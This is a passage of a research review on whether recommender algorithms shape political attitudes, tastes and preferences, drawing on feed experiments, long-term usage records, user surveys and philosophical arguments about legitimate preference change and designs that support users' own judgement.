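These effects are tiny, and only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although the researchers found no sign that dropout differed between groups. The result also makes the Meta experiments look less contradictory. All three of Meta's feed experiments estimated effects on affective polarisation of less than 0.03 standard deviations, which Meta's researchers reported as null. Stray and colleagues detected an effect of about the same size.

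The effect after several months was no larger than the one Piccardi and colleagues found after a week, although the feedback-loop models described earlier imply that effects build up over time. The comparison is rough because the earlier experiment included only people who saw a fair amount of politics on X and measured a slightly different outcome. Still, it does not support the idea that small daily nudges add up to a large change in hostility.

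In 2025, Liu and colleagues reported that experiments with slanted YouTube recommendations also found limited effects on polarisation from short-term exposure to a "filter bubble", in which the recommendations favour one political side. Stray and colleagues group this work with studies that use simulated platforms, and question how well such results apply to ordinary use. A short experiment also leaves little time for the process proposed for X, in which users follow accounts that then shape what they see for months.

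### How far persistence reconciles the results

The X and Meta experiments both found that switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political attitudes, whether on X, Facebook or Instagram. Nobody has published a test of switching it on at Facebook or Instagram, so the experiments can be compared only on switching it off. All of these results would make sense if the algorithm's influence persists through the accounts people follow and the groups they have joined. In that case, a legal right to a non-personalised feed would do little for people who have already spent years on a personalised one.

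An experiment that Levy published in 2021 provides some independent evidence that the accounts people follow affect their political attitudes. Levy asked people to subscribe to news outlets from the other political side. According to Stray and colleagues, this reduced affective polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations, close to the reduction they achieved by changing the ranking.

But persistence through followed accounts doesn't explain the result of the experiment on like-minded sources. Nyhan and colleagues reduced posts from the friends, groups and pages that people had accumulated, and attitudes still didn't change. The persistence explanation could hold only if two-thirds of the usual exposure was enough to sustain people's views, or if those views had become settled and no longer depended on the feed.

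The re-ranking experiments show that people who already use algorithmic feeds can still be influenced. Their participants' feelings towards the other party changed within a week when they saw less hostility. The simplest explanation is that the content matters more than whether an algorithm selected it, and that a chronological feed removes too little of the relevant content, but this is incomplete because the experiments measured different things. The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues changed feelings about the other party, which the X experiment did not. The X experiment changed opinions on Trump and Ukraine, which weren't among the main outcomes of the re-ranking studies.

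The platforms also differ in how much political content they show. Political posts made up about half of both feeds among X users who ran the extension, but only 13.5% of the average participant's Facebook feed and 5.3% of their Instagram feed. The definitions weren't identical, but a gap this wide could by itself explain why an algorithm affects political opinions on X more than on Facebook. The date may matter as well. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a switch to a chronological feed month by month and found that it raised engagement in about a third of the months and lowered it in the rest. The simulation covers engagement, not attitudes, but it suggests that results from one summer or one election may not hold at other times.

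Gauthier and colleagues suggest that persistence also explains why quitting a platform can change attitudes when switching feeds doesn't, because people who quit also stop seeing the accounts they follow. The evidence that quitting changes attitudes is mixed. Leaving Facebook reduced polarisation in a 2018 experiment. In 2020, researchers studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users and paid some of them to leave for six weeks. Leaving had close to no effect on polarisation. It may have reduced support for Trump, but that effect didn't meet the researchers' own threshold for significance.

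All of these experiments are limited because they change the feeds of only a tiny share of a platform's users. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that a person on a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found through their own algorithmic feeds and shared. People also write with the algorithm in mind. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that posts chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking left readers feeling worse about the other political side than posts from the chronological feed did. If that ranking also rewards people for writing such posts, the chronological feed will contain more of them too, and comparing the two feeds will understate the algorithm's effect. Measuring that effect would require changing the ranking for whole communities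 at once and tracking how their members' posts change.

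## What years of usage records show about changing tastes

The field experiments described so far lasted about six months at most, which may be too short for a taste to form or fade. Streaming services and shops have records of what people played or bought over many years, but these records don't show what people would have chosen without recommendations. That is harder to work out over several years, because people's tastes also change on their own.

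### Two listeners with the same record

A drop in the number of genres someone plays doesn't show whether recommendations caused it. Suppose two people each played songs from 20 genres a month in 2020 and from 14 in 2025. One is 25, relies on the service's playlists, and would still be playing 20 genres without them. The other is 50, never uses the playlists, and would have settled on the same 14 genres listening only to CDs.

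Researchers often try to solve this problem by comparing people who follow recommendations with people who ignore them. This can also fail if the two groups differ in age. Suppose that, over five years, following recommendations narrows anyone's tastes by two genres, while ageing narrows the tastes of people over 40 by six genres and doesn't narrow those of younger people. Suppose also that most people who follow recommendations are young and most who ignore them are over 40.

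| | Followers | Ignorers |
|---|---|---|
| Genres lost by people under 40 | 2 | 0 |
| Genres lost by people over 40 | 8 | 6 |
| Share of the group over 40 | 20% | 80% |
| Average loss | 3.2 | 4.8 |

People who followed the recommendations narrowed their listening less than those who didn't, even though the recommendations narrowed the listening of everyone who used them. Comparing people of the same age gives the correct effect, a loss of two genres. But researchers can only adjust for traits they have data on, and listening records don't show who was curious or who had just had a child.

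The recommender can change as well. In the sleep-reminder campaign that Luo and colleagues studied, people's viewing probably shifted because the recommender had learned what they already liked.

### Followers and ignorers on MovieLens and Taobao

*Exploring the filter bubble* (2014), by Nguyen and colleagues, is the best-known early study of this kind and uses the rating histories of MovieLens users. "Filter bubble" is the writer Eli Pariser's term for the ever narrower range of material that personalisation can show people. The researchers dropped each user's first 15 ratings and those from the next three months, partly because new users rate many films they saw before joining. They divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten. They classed users as followers if they had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks, and as ignorers if they had taken none.

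The researchers measured variety by comparing films' descriptive tags. The films that MovieLens recommended became more alike over time, and so did the films people rated. But the range of films narrowed less for users who followed the recommendations than for those who ignored them. The researchers concluded that this narrowing happens naturally as preferences develop, and that a recommender can slow it.

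Natural narrowing is plausible, and the model in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* offers a mechanism for it. The idea that recommendations slow it is less certain, because people who rate dozens of films on a recommendation site without ever taking its advice are an unusual comparison group. The study also left out everyone between the two extremes, and the overall narrowing was small.

In *Understanding Echo Chambers in E-commerce Recommender Systems* (2020), Ge, Zhao and colleagues applied a similar method to Taobao, a Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba, and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They started with five months of records from 86,192 users in 2019 and discarded the first two months. They classed users as followers if they clicked on something in at least 80% of the pages of recommendations they saw, and as ignorers if they did so in at most 20%. They represented each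 user's interests by averaging the lists of numbers that described the items the user clicked, then sorted users into clusters with similar interests. They did this for each person's first 100 clicks and again for the last 100.

If recommendations reinforce interests, followers should be more likely than ignorers to stay grouped with the same people. Ge and colleagues measured this with an index that equals 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they match no better than chance. For clicks, it was 0.099 among followers and 0.077 among ignorers. For purchases, it was 0.065 and 0.064, which are indistinguishable. They suggest that purchases depend on what people can afford, so a reinforced interest may not show up in them.

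Both click figures are close to zero, so most of the grouping had disappeared within three months whether or not people followed recommendations. The difference between the two figures is small compared with that decline.

A second index measured how well the original clusters still fitted people's later clicks. It fell by an average of 48.4 points for followers and 51.0 for ignorers, and Ge and colleagues took the smaller fall among followers as further evidence of reinforcement. But they had divided the followers into more clusters, and the fall gets smaller as the number of clusters rises. With 20 clusters for each group, their published figures show a fall of 52.2 points for followers and 50.7 for ignorers. Followers had the larger fall at every number of clusters reported for both groups, so this index is evidence against reinforcement when the groups are divided into equal numbers of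 clusters.

The items recommended to followers became slightly more alike. The average distance between them fell from 1.0945 to 1.0882, or about 0.6%, while for ignorers it barely changed. Ge and colleagues think these narrower lists reinforced people's interests. But followers' interests could equally have narrowed the lists, because the recommender is trained on their clicks and will offer less variety to someone with steady interests.

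The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that recommendations narrowed, at least for people who used them. The MovieLens study then measured the range of films people rated, while the Taobao study measured how much people's interests changed. Interests can be stable without being narrow, as when a shopper clicks on tents, saucepans and novels in January and again in May.

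### Music, age and disrupted routines

A much larger study compared different kinds of listening by the same people. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, analysed about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million users in July 2019. They represented each song as an arrow, using 850 million playlists, so that songs people often put together point in similar directions. A user's score is

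$$GS=\frac{1}{\sum_j w_j}\sum_j w_j\cos(\vec s_j,\vec\mu)$$

where $w_j$ is the number of times the user played song $j$, $\vec s_j$ is that song's arrow and $\vec\mu$ is the average of all the arrows, weighted by plays. Someone who plays only one song scores 1. Someone who divides their time equally between two songs whose arrows are of equal length and at right angles scores about 0.71. Lower scores therefore mean more varied listening.

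For nearly everyone, the music they chose themselves was more varied than the music Spotify chose for them. People whose listening had become more varied since July 2018 also tended to have shifted from Spotify's selections towards their own playlists. We would expect this if recommendations narrowed taste, but also if people put on a radio station when they want more of the same and search when they feel adventurous. Comparing each person with themselves rules out differences in age or personality, but not in their reasons for listening, and Anderson and colleagues say they can't tell whether the recommendations caused the difference.

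*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) provides better evidence of a causal effect. It reports a randomised test on Spotify in which personalised podcast recommendations narrowed what individuals streamed.

Anderson and colleagues also counted hand-made editorial playlists as Spotify's selections, which may hide differences between the effects of editorial and algorithmic recommendations. *Follow the guides* (2021) separated the two in streaming histories and found that they could have opposite effects on the variety of people's listening, depending on the type of listener.

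The variety in each person's listening was fairly stable. Variety scores in July 2018 had a correlation of 0.72 with scores one month later and 0.56 with scores a year later. If the one-month correlation is below 1 only because a single month is a noisy sample, the underlying correlation over the year was about 0.78. Tastes themselves may have been less stable, because someone who switched from jazz to heavy metal could keep the same score.

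Longer records show how much tastes may change with age. *Soundtracks of Our Lives* (Golubovikj, Ferwerda and colleagues, 2025) uses data from Last.fm, a site where people log the music they play on other services. The data cover 15 years, more than 40,000 users and 542 million plays, according to the University of Gothenburg's *We get less favourite songs as we age*. Listening broadened as teenagers became adults and narrowed later in life, when people kept returning to the songs of their youth. Older listeners also had fewer favourites in common with their peers.

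The Spotify data are partly consistent with this. Users over 45 chose less varied music for themselves than users aged 18 to 24 did, but the music Spotify chose for the older users was more varied.

Many of the people in the Last.fm data used streaming services with recommenders, so the curve already includes whatever effect those had. It therefore can't serve as a baseline for how taste changes naturally, with any extra narrowing blamed on recommenders. Fifteen years is also too short to follow anyone from school to retirement, so any curve for a whole lifetime has to combine data from different generations, who grew up with different music and different ways of finding it.

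Events in people's lives can also change what they listen to. *Disrupted routines anticipate musical exploration* (Kim, Askin and Evans, 2024) analysed more than 100 million plays by tens of thousands of listeners in several countries. When people travelled, their listening became more varied and moved towards what was popular at their destination. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, it also became more varied, but shifted towards music from their own region. Researchers who compared 2019 with 2021 and ignored the lockdowns could easily have attributed this change to a recommender.

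*Streaming Platforms, Filter Bubbles, and Cultural Inequalities* (Coavoux and Aussant, 2025) matched users and non-users of streaming platforms in a 2018 French survey and found that users had more varied tastes in music, films and especially television. Matching can't remove every difference between the groups, since people who are curious about culture may be more likely to subscribe. A subscription also provides a huge catalogue as well as a recommender, so streaming could broaden what people listen to even if Spotify's playlists are narrower than what its users would pick from the same catalogue.

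### Narrow by which measure?

Researchers can miss narrowing in usage records if they sort content only into broad categories. For example, someone might watch videos about sport, cooking and comedy all year, but go from watching six sports to watching only boxing. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) describes a study that found this pattern, which its researchers called a "deep filter bubble", and found that young and male users were more prone to it. Another study it describes found that conventional recommenders made users more like one another without much reducing the variety each person consumed.

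The findings also depend on how long a period the records cover. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), a study of TikTok viewing, found that people spent much of their watch time on a few kinds of video over short periods but saw a varied mix over longer ones. Over time, TikTok also recommended less popular videos to them, and they spent more time on the app. This could mean that the system was getting better at finding what each person likes, or that it was cultivating niche tastes. *A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (2025) reports a growing filter bubble among inactive users over only seven days, which is too short to distinguish a trend from a temporary change.

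New users are especially useful to study because the recommender starts out knowing little about them. *Toward a recursive process model of problematic short-form video use* describes a study that followed new users of a large short-video platform for a year. The videos they watched became more alike, and users who arrived with narrow preferences accounted for part of this narrowing. More accurate personalisation didn't necessarily increase it, though one would expect it to if the algorithm were the main cause.

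Usage records are more consistent about what people see than about what they come to like. *Consensus or conflict?*, a review of research on recommenders and polarisation, finds that the evidence better supports the view that recommenders show people a narrower or different selection than the view that they cut people off completely from other material.

### Whether Amazon made it harder to change

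Another way to look for influence is to measure how hard it is for users to change their preferences. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) used Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 to test the theory that companies make such changes harder because they profit from predictable customers.

Rystrøm scored a reader's interest in a category by multiplying each book's star rating by its relevance to the category, then adding the results. In the thriller category, a fully relevant book with five stars and a half-relevant crime novel with four would give $5+2=7$. Rystrøm counted a reader's preference as changed when this score fell from more than two standard deviations above the reader's recent average to more than two below. The "Barrier-to-Exit" is the sum of the scores in between. If those were 7, 5 and 4, the barrier would be 16.

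After adjusting for how many ratings people gave, Rystrøm found that the barrier grew by 1.8% a year, or

$$1.018^{20}\approx 1.43$$

a rise of about 43% over the two decades. The trend is statistically very clear, but it is weak evidence of manipulation, and Rystrøm doesn't claim to have found a "smoking gun". The barrier would also grow if readers gave more generous ratings or lost interest in a genre more gradually. Amazon's recommender relied on browsing and purchases, which the data don't include, and there was no comparison with a bookshop that had no recommender.

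Also, only about 50,000 of some 15 million users rated enough books and changed enough to have a barrier. If Amazon had trapped some readers completely in one genre, they would be missing from the results because they never completed a change, so the method can't detect the most extreme cases of trapping.

### Replaying real viewing histories on YouTube

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, came closer to a causal answer by combining records with an experiment. They selected 125 viewing histories from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans, collected from October 2021 to December 2022. Thirty-two of the histories were almost entirely centrist and 93 included substantial far-right viewing. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had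 the same information about all four. One account then watched the real person's next 60 videos. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One took the top video in the sidebar, one a random video from the sidebar and one a random video from the homepage.

On average, the accounts that followed the suggestions watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people had watched. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. It was also larger after people had watched several far-right videos in quick succession, which suggests that such bursts reflect a change in what the person wants rather than the effect of YouTube's recommendations.

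The researchers also measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when someone's viewing changes, a question similar to Rystrøm's about Amazon. Accounts with a far-right history switched to a centrist's viewing habits. After about 30 videos, far-right recommendations had almost disappeared from the sidebar, regardless of the length of the earlier history. The homepage adjusted more slowly, especially for accounts with a longer history, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90.

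This is good evidence that YouTube's recommender wasn't steering these viewers towards extremes at the time. It doesn't cover phones, or the years before YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce viewing of borderline content. The accounts also played several months' worth of videos in two or three days, and YouTube might respond differently to viewing at a normal pace.

The more basic limitation is how Hosseinmardi and colleagues measure what they call the user's preference. They subtract what an account following the suggestions watched from what the person watched, but the real people had been using YouTube with its recommendations all along. If those recommendations had encouraged someone's interest in partisan videos in 2018, this method would count the interest as the person's own in 2022. The automated accounts also had no tastes for the videos to change.

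## What users want on reflection and the argument for protecting their judgement

Viewing records don't show whether people wanted what a recommender gave them, so some researchers have asked them. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension hid the page while it collected the first ten posts from each person's algorithmic feed. The researchers also collected the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked questions about each post, including whether the person wanted "to be shown tweets like" it. A yes counted as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and a no as −1.

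People wanted the algorithm's posts slightly more than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, which is equivalent to about one post in 50 moving from "indifferent" to "yes". They wanted the algorithm's political posts less than the chronological feed's, by 0.18 standard deviations, or about one post in 15 moving from "yes" to "indifferent". Both differences are small, and the average answer for the chronological feed was about 0.5, so people wanted most of what either feed showed them. Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, but these answers suggest that the extra time brought them little more of what they said they wanted.

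The researchers also simulated a third feed, made of the ten posts each person said they wanted most. Its average score was 0.89, which is unsurprising because the researchers used the same answers to choose the posts and to score them. These posts also made readers happier and less angry than the algorithm's did, which is more informative. However, the simulated feed was less partisan mainly because it left out posts from the other political side. The share of political posts attacking the other side hardly changed, at 33% compared with 34% in the algorithm's feed. When the researchers broke ties against hostile posts, the share fell to 17%, and the feed still matched what people said they wanted just as well. The researchers had only about 20 posts per person to choose from, and a platform with thousands might find more civil posts from the other side.

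### What people regret

People can want to see each post in a feed and still regret the time they spent on it. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024) asked phone users to rate their agreement with the statement "I feel regret about this phone use session" from 1 to 7. The researchers used a language model to infer users' activities from 34,000 screenshots. People most regretted viewing recommended content and comment threads, followed by content from accounts they subscribed to. They regretted messaging and searching less.

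*Before You Scroll Again* (2026) describes a study of 86,402 sessions of app use. Whether people had opened the app for a purpose or out of habit predicted how meaningful or problematic the session felt, but the session's length did not. The paper also describes another study, in which most regretted sessions began with a purpose and then drifted into mindless use.

None of this shows that recommendations cause regret. Tired or bored people may be more likely to scroll through a recommended feed, and they might have regretted whatever else they did that evening. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign people to different feeds and ask them the same question.

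Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. A survey with a mock feed had found this gap in 34 of the 38 people who met the other conditions, but they were paid online volunteers, and so small a group is weak evidence of how common the gap is. The researchers then asked the 20 participants to build a news feed for an invented person, partly so that they wouldn't just try to make themselves look good. The participants used more reliable sources than an engagement-maximising feed did, and rated their own feeds as more satisfying. They weighed accuracy and diversity against what the person would enjoy, and included some entertaining posts. The study didn't test whether they would read such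 a feed every day, which is harder than building one for someone else.

### A model with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how a platform could make its users worse off even if its only aim were to please them. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, even though the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

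In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self gets a value $v$ from each item while it is still interested, and after each item there is a chance $q$ that it wants more. The time spent on each item would be worth $W$ elsewhere. Each item also has a chance $p$, called "moreishness", of hooking the impulsive self, in which case the user goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave.

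The reflective self stays interested for $1/(1-q)$ items on average and gains $v-W$ from each. After that, the impulsive self keeps the user there for another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each of these costs $W$ and brings nothing. The expected number of items $T$ and the expected net benefit $S$ are therefore

$$T=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad S=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If $S$ would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all. The table shows what happens when $v=2$, $W=1$ and $q=0.8$.

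| Moreishness $p$ | Items viewed | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 0.83 | 0 | 0 |

If a platform makes its content steadily more moreish, its sessions double in length, and then the user suddenly leaves. Until the user leaves, the platform's data look the same as if it were improving. For example, the platform could also lengthen sessions from five items to eight by raising $q$ to 0.875 and leaving $p$ at zero, but the user's benefit would then be 8 instead of 2.

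Moreishness isn't always bad, because gripping content can also be better. If raising $p$ to 0.5 also raised $v$ to 2.5, the benefit would be 6.5, more than the original 5.

A survey could help distinguish these cases. If users in the third row said they had wanted to see five items, the platform would know that three of the eight were unwanted. But the platform shouldn't simply minimise unwanted viewing, because people who never open the app have none.

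The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal both what people want and how rationally they pursue it.

### The argument for protecting judgement

The users in this model want the same things throughout. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) distinguishes self-control problems like theirs from cases in which a nudge creates the preference that people later use to judge it. The argument for protecting people's judgement is mainly about the second kind of case.

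The argument for protecting users' judgement starts from the claim that outside influence can change what people want. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) cites an experiment in which researchers secretly altered people's recorded answers, and many people then changed their views to match. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if they had no strong preference before. The evidence about commercial recommenders is weaker. Displayed ratings changed what students would pay for songs, and X's algorithm changed some political opinions, but nobody has shown that a recommender permanently changed someone's tastes.

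A system that changes people's preferences usually also measures its success by the changed preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to love them if he did. The system scores −100 the first time it shows him one and 100 each time after that, because by then he approves. Over ten rounds it scores 800, but by Bob's original preferences those rounds are worth −1,000.

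Bob's satisfaction afterwards can't by itself justify what the system did, because he would be equally satisfied whether it had helped him discover something valuable or manipulated him. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2023) makes a similar point about governments in *Nudging for changing selves*. He imagines someone who prefers to remain childless until the government nudges them into adopting. They love the child and are glad of the nudge, but it still seems wrong for the government to have pushed them towards a life they didn't want.

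Judging everything by a person's original preferences doesn't solve the problem. If Bob already loved conspiracy theories when the system first measured his preferences, it would keep showing them to him and might prevent him from growing out of them. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either allowed influence that seems objectionable or was so cautious that the system would often do nothing. They also point out that the influence can seem welcome if the same numbers describe a different story, such as Bob learning to enjoy exercise.

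If neither a person's old preferences nor their new ones can settle whether a change was good for them, it makes sense to ask how the change came about and whether the person could understand and resist it. This argument is weaker when success can be measured independently of their preferences. In Bohren and colleagues' quiz markets, participants' earnings showed whether a recommendation had helped them, whatever they thought of it. Films, music and politics have no such measure, so the argument is strongest there.

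### Tests of a legitimate change

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask for users' consent by warning them before showing something likely to change their preferences, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also show users what it had inferred about them, such as a love of 1970s musicals, and ask whether they agreed. Some people would welcome a change in their preferences, including one of the two researchers, who dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them.

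Consent requires forecasting how a recommendation will affect someone, and the forecasting models described earlier were least reliable for the recommender that changed users most. Ashton and Franklin also acknowledge that a system could first change what people want to want and then get their genuine consent.

A second test is whether people are aware of the influence. Awareness gives them a chance to resist, but it isn't enough. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, more than half of the people who were shown a warning and "Sponsored" labels still chose a sponsored book.

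Thaler and Sunstein proposed judging a nudge by whether people would be glad of it afterwards if they had all the relevant facts, time to reflect and no errors in their reasoning. The example of the adopted child shows the weakness of that test. Pettigrew gives a counterexample to the obvious repair, which is to require approval both before and after. Suppose someone values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If they adopt, they will value those lives at 12 and 8 respectively. They would favour adopting at both times, yet they would go from a life they valued at 120 to one they valued at 12.

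Pettigrew's solution is to average the values of the earlier and later selves. If the earlier self gets three-quarters of the weight, adopting scores

$$\tfrac{3}{4}\times 128+\tfrac{1}{4}\times 12=99$$

This is less than 120, so the nudge fails. But the nudge in the original example passes under the same method. There, the person first values parenthood at 8 and childlessness at 12, then comes to value parenthood at 128. The weighted average for parenthood is 38, well above 12, and Pettigrew accepts that the nudge would be legitimate. The later self needs only more than one-thirtieth of the weight for parenthood to score higher. A recommender that could make people extremely enthusiastic about something would therefore pass this test easily.

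### Limiting how far preferences move

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limiting the change itself, whether or not people end up liking it. Let $\theta_t$ be a person's preferences at time $t$, $\pi$ the recommender under test and $\pi_0$ a baseline recommender for comparison. The influence at time $t$ is

$$\Delta(t)=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

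where $d$ is a measure of distance and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over everything that might happen under each recommender. A recommender is acceptable only if

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta(t)\le B\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta(t)\le\delta_{\max}\ \text{ for every } t$$

$B$ is a budget for the total influence, and $\delta_{\max}$ limits the influence at any one time.

In the earlier news example, the reader's interest started at 0.4 and rose by 0.1 with each sensational story, up to 0.9. Suppose the baseline shows only dry news, so interest stays at 0.4. Over ten rounds of sensational news, the gaps from this baseline add up to 3.5. With a budget of 1.5, the system could show one sensational story at the start, which would use 0.9, but not two, which would use 1.7.

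The formula has two weaknesses. Kanwal and Tran intend the second limit to control the speed of change, but it limits how far the person is from the baseline. A system could move someone to $\delta_{\max}$ in a single step. Limiting speed would require comparing each gap with the one before. The formula also compares averages, so opposite changes can cancel out. If a recommender were equally likely to push someone far left or far right, the average might not move.

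Kanwal and Tran combine this limit with other constraints. One requires that the system doesn't, on average, reduce the accuracy of factual beliefs that affect people's preferences. This would count against a service that exaggerated how much viewers would like its most profitable film. Another requires that people endorse what happened when they judge it by their final preferences. Without the limit on influence, the system could meet this requirement by changing those preferences. The proposal is only a sketch, with no experiments and no recommended values for $B$ or $\delta_{\max}$.

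### Objections and replies

Critics can object that there is no neutral baseline. The total gap in the news example exceeded the budget of 1.5 under the earlier baseline, but it is only 1.3 when measured against the random recommender that Carroll and colleagues used in 2022. Kanwal and Tran accept that choosing a baseline is a moral decision, and suggest that a human tutor might be the right comparison for educational software. They also warn that a baseline of no intervention could protect an addiction or a prejudice. An operator could reduce the problem by using several reasonable baselines, such as a chronological feed and a human editor's selection. A recommender that moved people far from all of them would deserve investigation, even if none was neutral.

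Teachers and friends change people's tastes too, and few people think they should stop. This is a good objection to banning preference change altogether, but a weaker one to rules about how the change happens. Franklin and colleagues point out that people have preferences about what changes them, and usually welcome learning. A student who takes a course on opera has chosen to be influenced, knows who is doing it and can argue back. A recommender could give users a similar choice by asking whether they want to explore an unfamiliar genre. Friends can be manipulative, and children don't choose their teachers, so the contrast isn't perfect. But a recommender can test thousands of approaches on millions of people and keep whichever holds their attention longest, which friends and teachers don't usually do.

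People's stated wishes are also unreliable, because their answers depend on how the question is worded and they may give the answer that sounds best. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, raises a deeper problem for Thaler and Sunstein's approach, which relies on the preferences people would have if they made no errors. If people often construct their preferences when asked, there may be no such preferences to discover. This is a much stronger objection to treating survey answers as the truth and ranking everything by them than to helping people compare their options, which a service can do without knowing what they really want. People with unsettled preferences have more reason to want such help, since they are probably easier to steer.

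Protecting people's judgement can become paternalism. Someone may sincerely enjoy two hours of silly videos, and a designer who sides with their reflective self may just be imposing the designer's own taste. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that with life-changing decisions, people might be happy with whichever option they chose, so there may be no single answer to what they want on reflection. Pettigrew notes that some people would rather make their own mistakes than be steered to a better choice. He suggests asking people whether they are glad of the nudge as well as the choice. Designers could ask the same about protective features, which also steer people, and let users switch them off.

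An off switch doesn't settle every case. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to order some. Obeying the first instruction overrides what she wants now, while obeying the second makes the first useless. The assistant could offer a compromise when she sets the rule, such as letting her cancel it after a day's wait. The wait would outlast a brief craving without holding her to a decision she no longer agreed with.

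## Tests of designs that support the user's own judgement

A system that helps people choose can recommend an answer and try to persuade them to accept it, or it can give them what they need to decide for themselves. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, illustrates the difference with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to decide and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it, but never gives an answer. When Miller described the two friends during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

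Most recommenders tell the user which option to choose. Adding an explanation doesn't change that, because it usually just justifies the recommended option over the others. Miller proposes "evaluative AI", which may rule out unlikely options but lets the user decide which of the rest to examine, and shows the evidence for and against each. In Miller's example, a program for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven possible conditions to three. The doctor picks one and sees which features of the lesion support that diagnosis and which count against it.

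### Choosing a laptop

The same approach would work for a purchase. Suppose a student has $900 to spend on a laptop for lectures and some video editing. An ordinary shopping assistant might recommend laptop A and highlight its speed. An evaluative assistant would rule out the models that cost more than $900 or can't run the editing software, and present the rest.

| Laptop | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
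| A, $850 | Edits video quickly, large screen | Weighs 2.3 kg, battery lasts 5 hours |
| B, $700 | Weighs 1.2 kg, battery lasts 12 hours | Slow at exporting video |
| C, $600 | Cheapest, easy to repair | Dim screen, battery lasts 6 hours |

The student leans towards B and asks how slow it is. If exporting a short film takes 20 minutes, that may not matter to someone who does it twice a term. An early favourite isn't necessarily a problem. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. Those who kept an open mind about everything did little better than those who fixated on their first idea.

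Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use a formula to calculate how strongly a fact $x$ supports a hypothesis $h$:

$$\text{woe}(h\mid x)=\log\frac{P(x\mid h)}{P(x\mid \text{not }h)}$$

Let $h$ be the hypothesis that a buyer will keep laptop B. Suppose 60% of buyers who kept it carried it every day, compared with 20% of those who returned it. Carrying a laptop daily has a weight of $\log 3$, or 1.10, in favour of B. If 10% of those who kept it edited video, compared with 40% of those who returned it, editing has a weight of −1.39. The total is −0.29, slightly against B. But the student rarely edits, and could reasonably halve the second weight, making the total 0.41 in favour. A system that showed only its final recommendation would hide how much the answer depends on the importance of editing to this student.

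Miller acknowledges that evaluative AI doesn't help people work out what they value, that it probably takes more effort than a recommendation, and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. The system also still selects the evidence, so it could disparage rival products with a slanted table, much as the chatbots disparaged them in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment.

### Making people think before they see the advice

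A milder approach keeps the recommendation but makes people think before they accept it. Researchers call such features cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine, where they include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested them online with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think*, an influential early study. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then replace it with a similar-tasting one with less. A simulated assistant identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

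Some participants saw the assistant's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds. The table shows how often people found the right ingredient. The figures for correct advice can be calculated from the other two columns, because a quarter of the suggestions were wrong.

| Help | Advice correct | Advice wrong | All meals |
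|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 49% | 42% |
| Advice shown immediately | 72% | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 67% | 27% | 57% |

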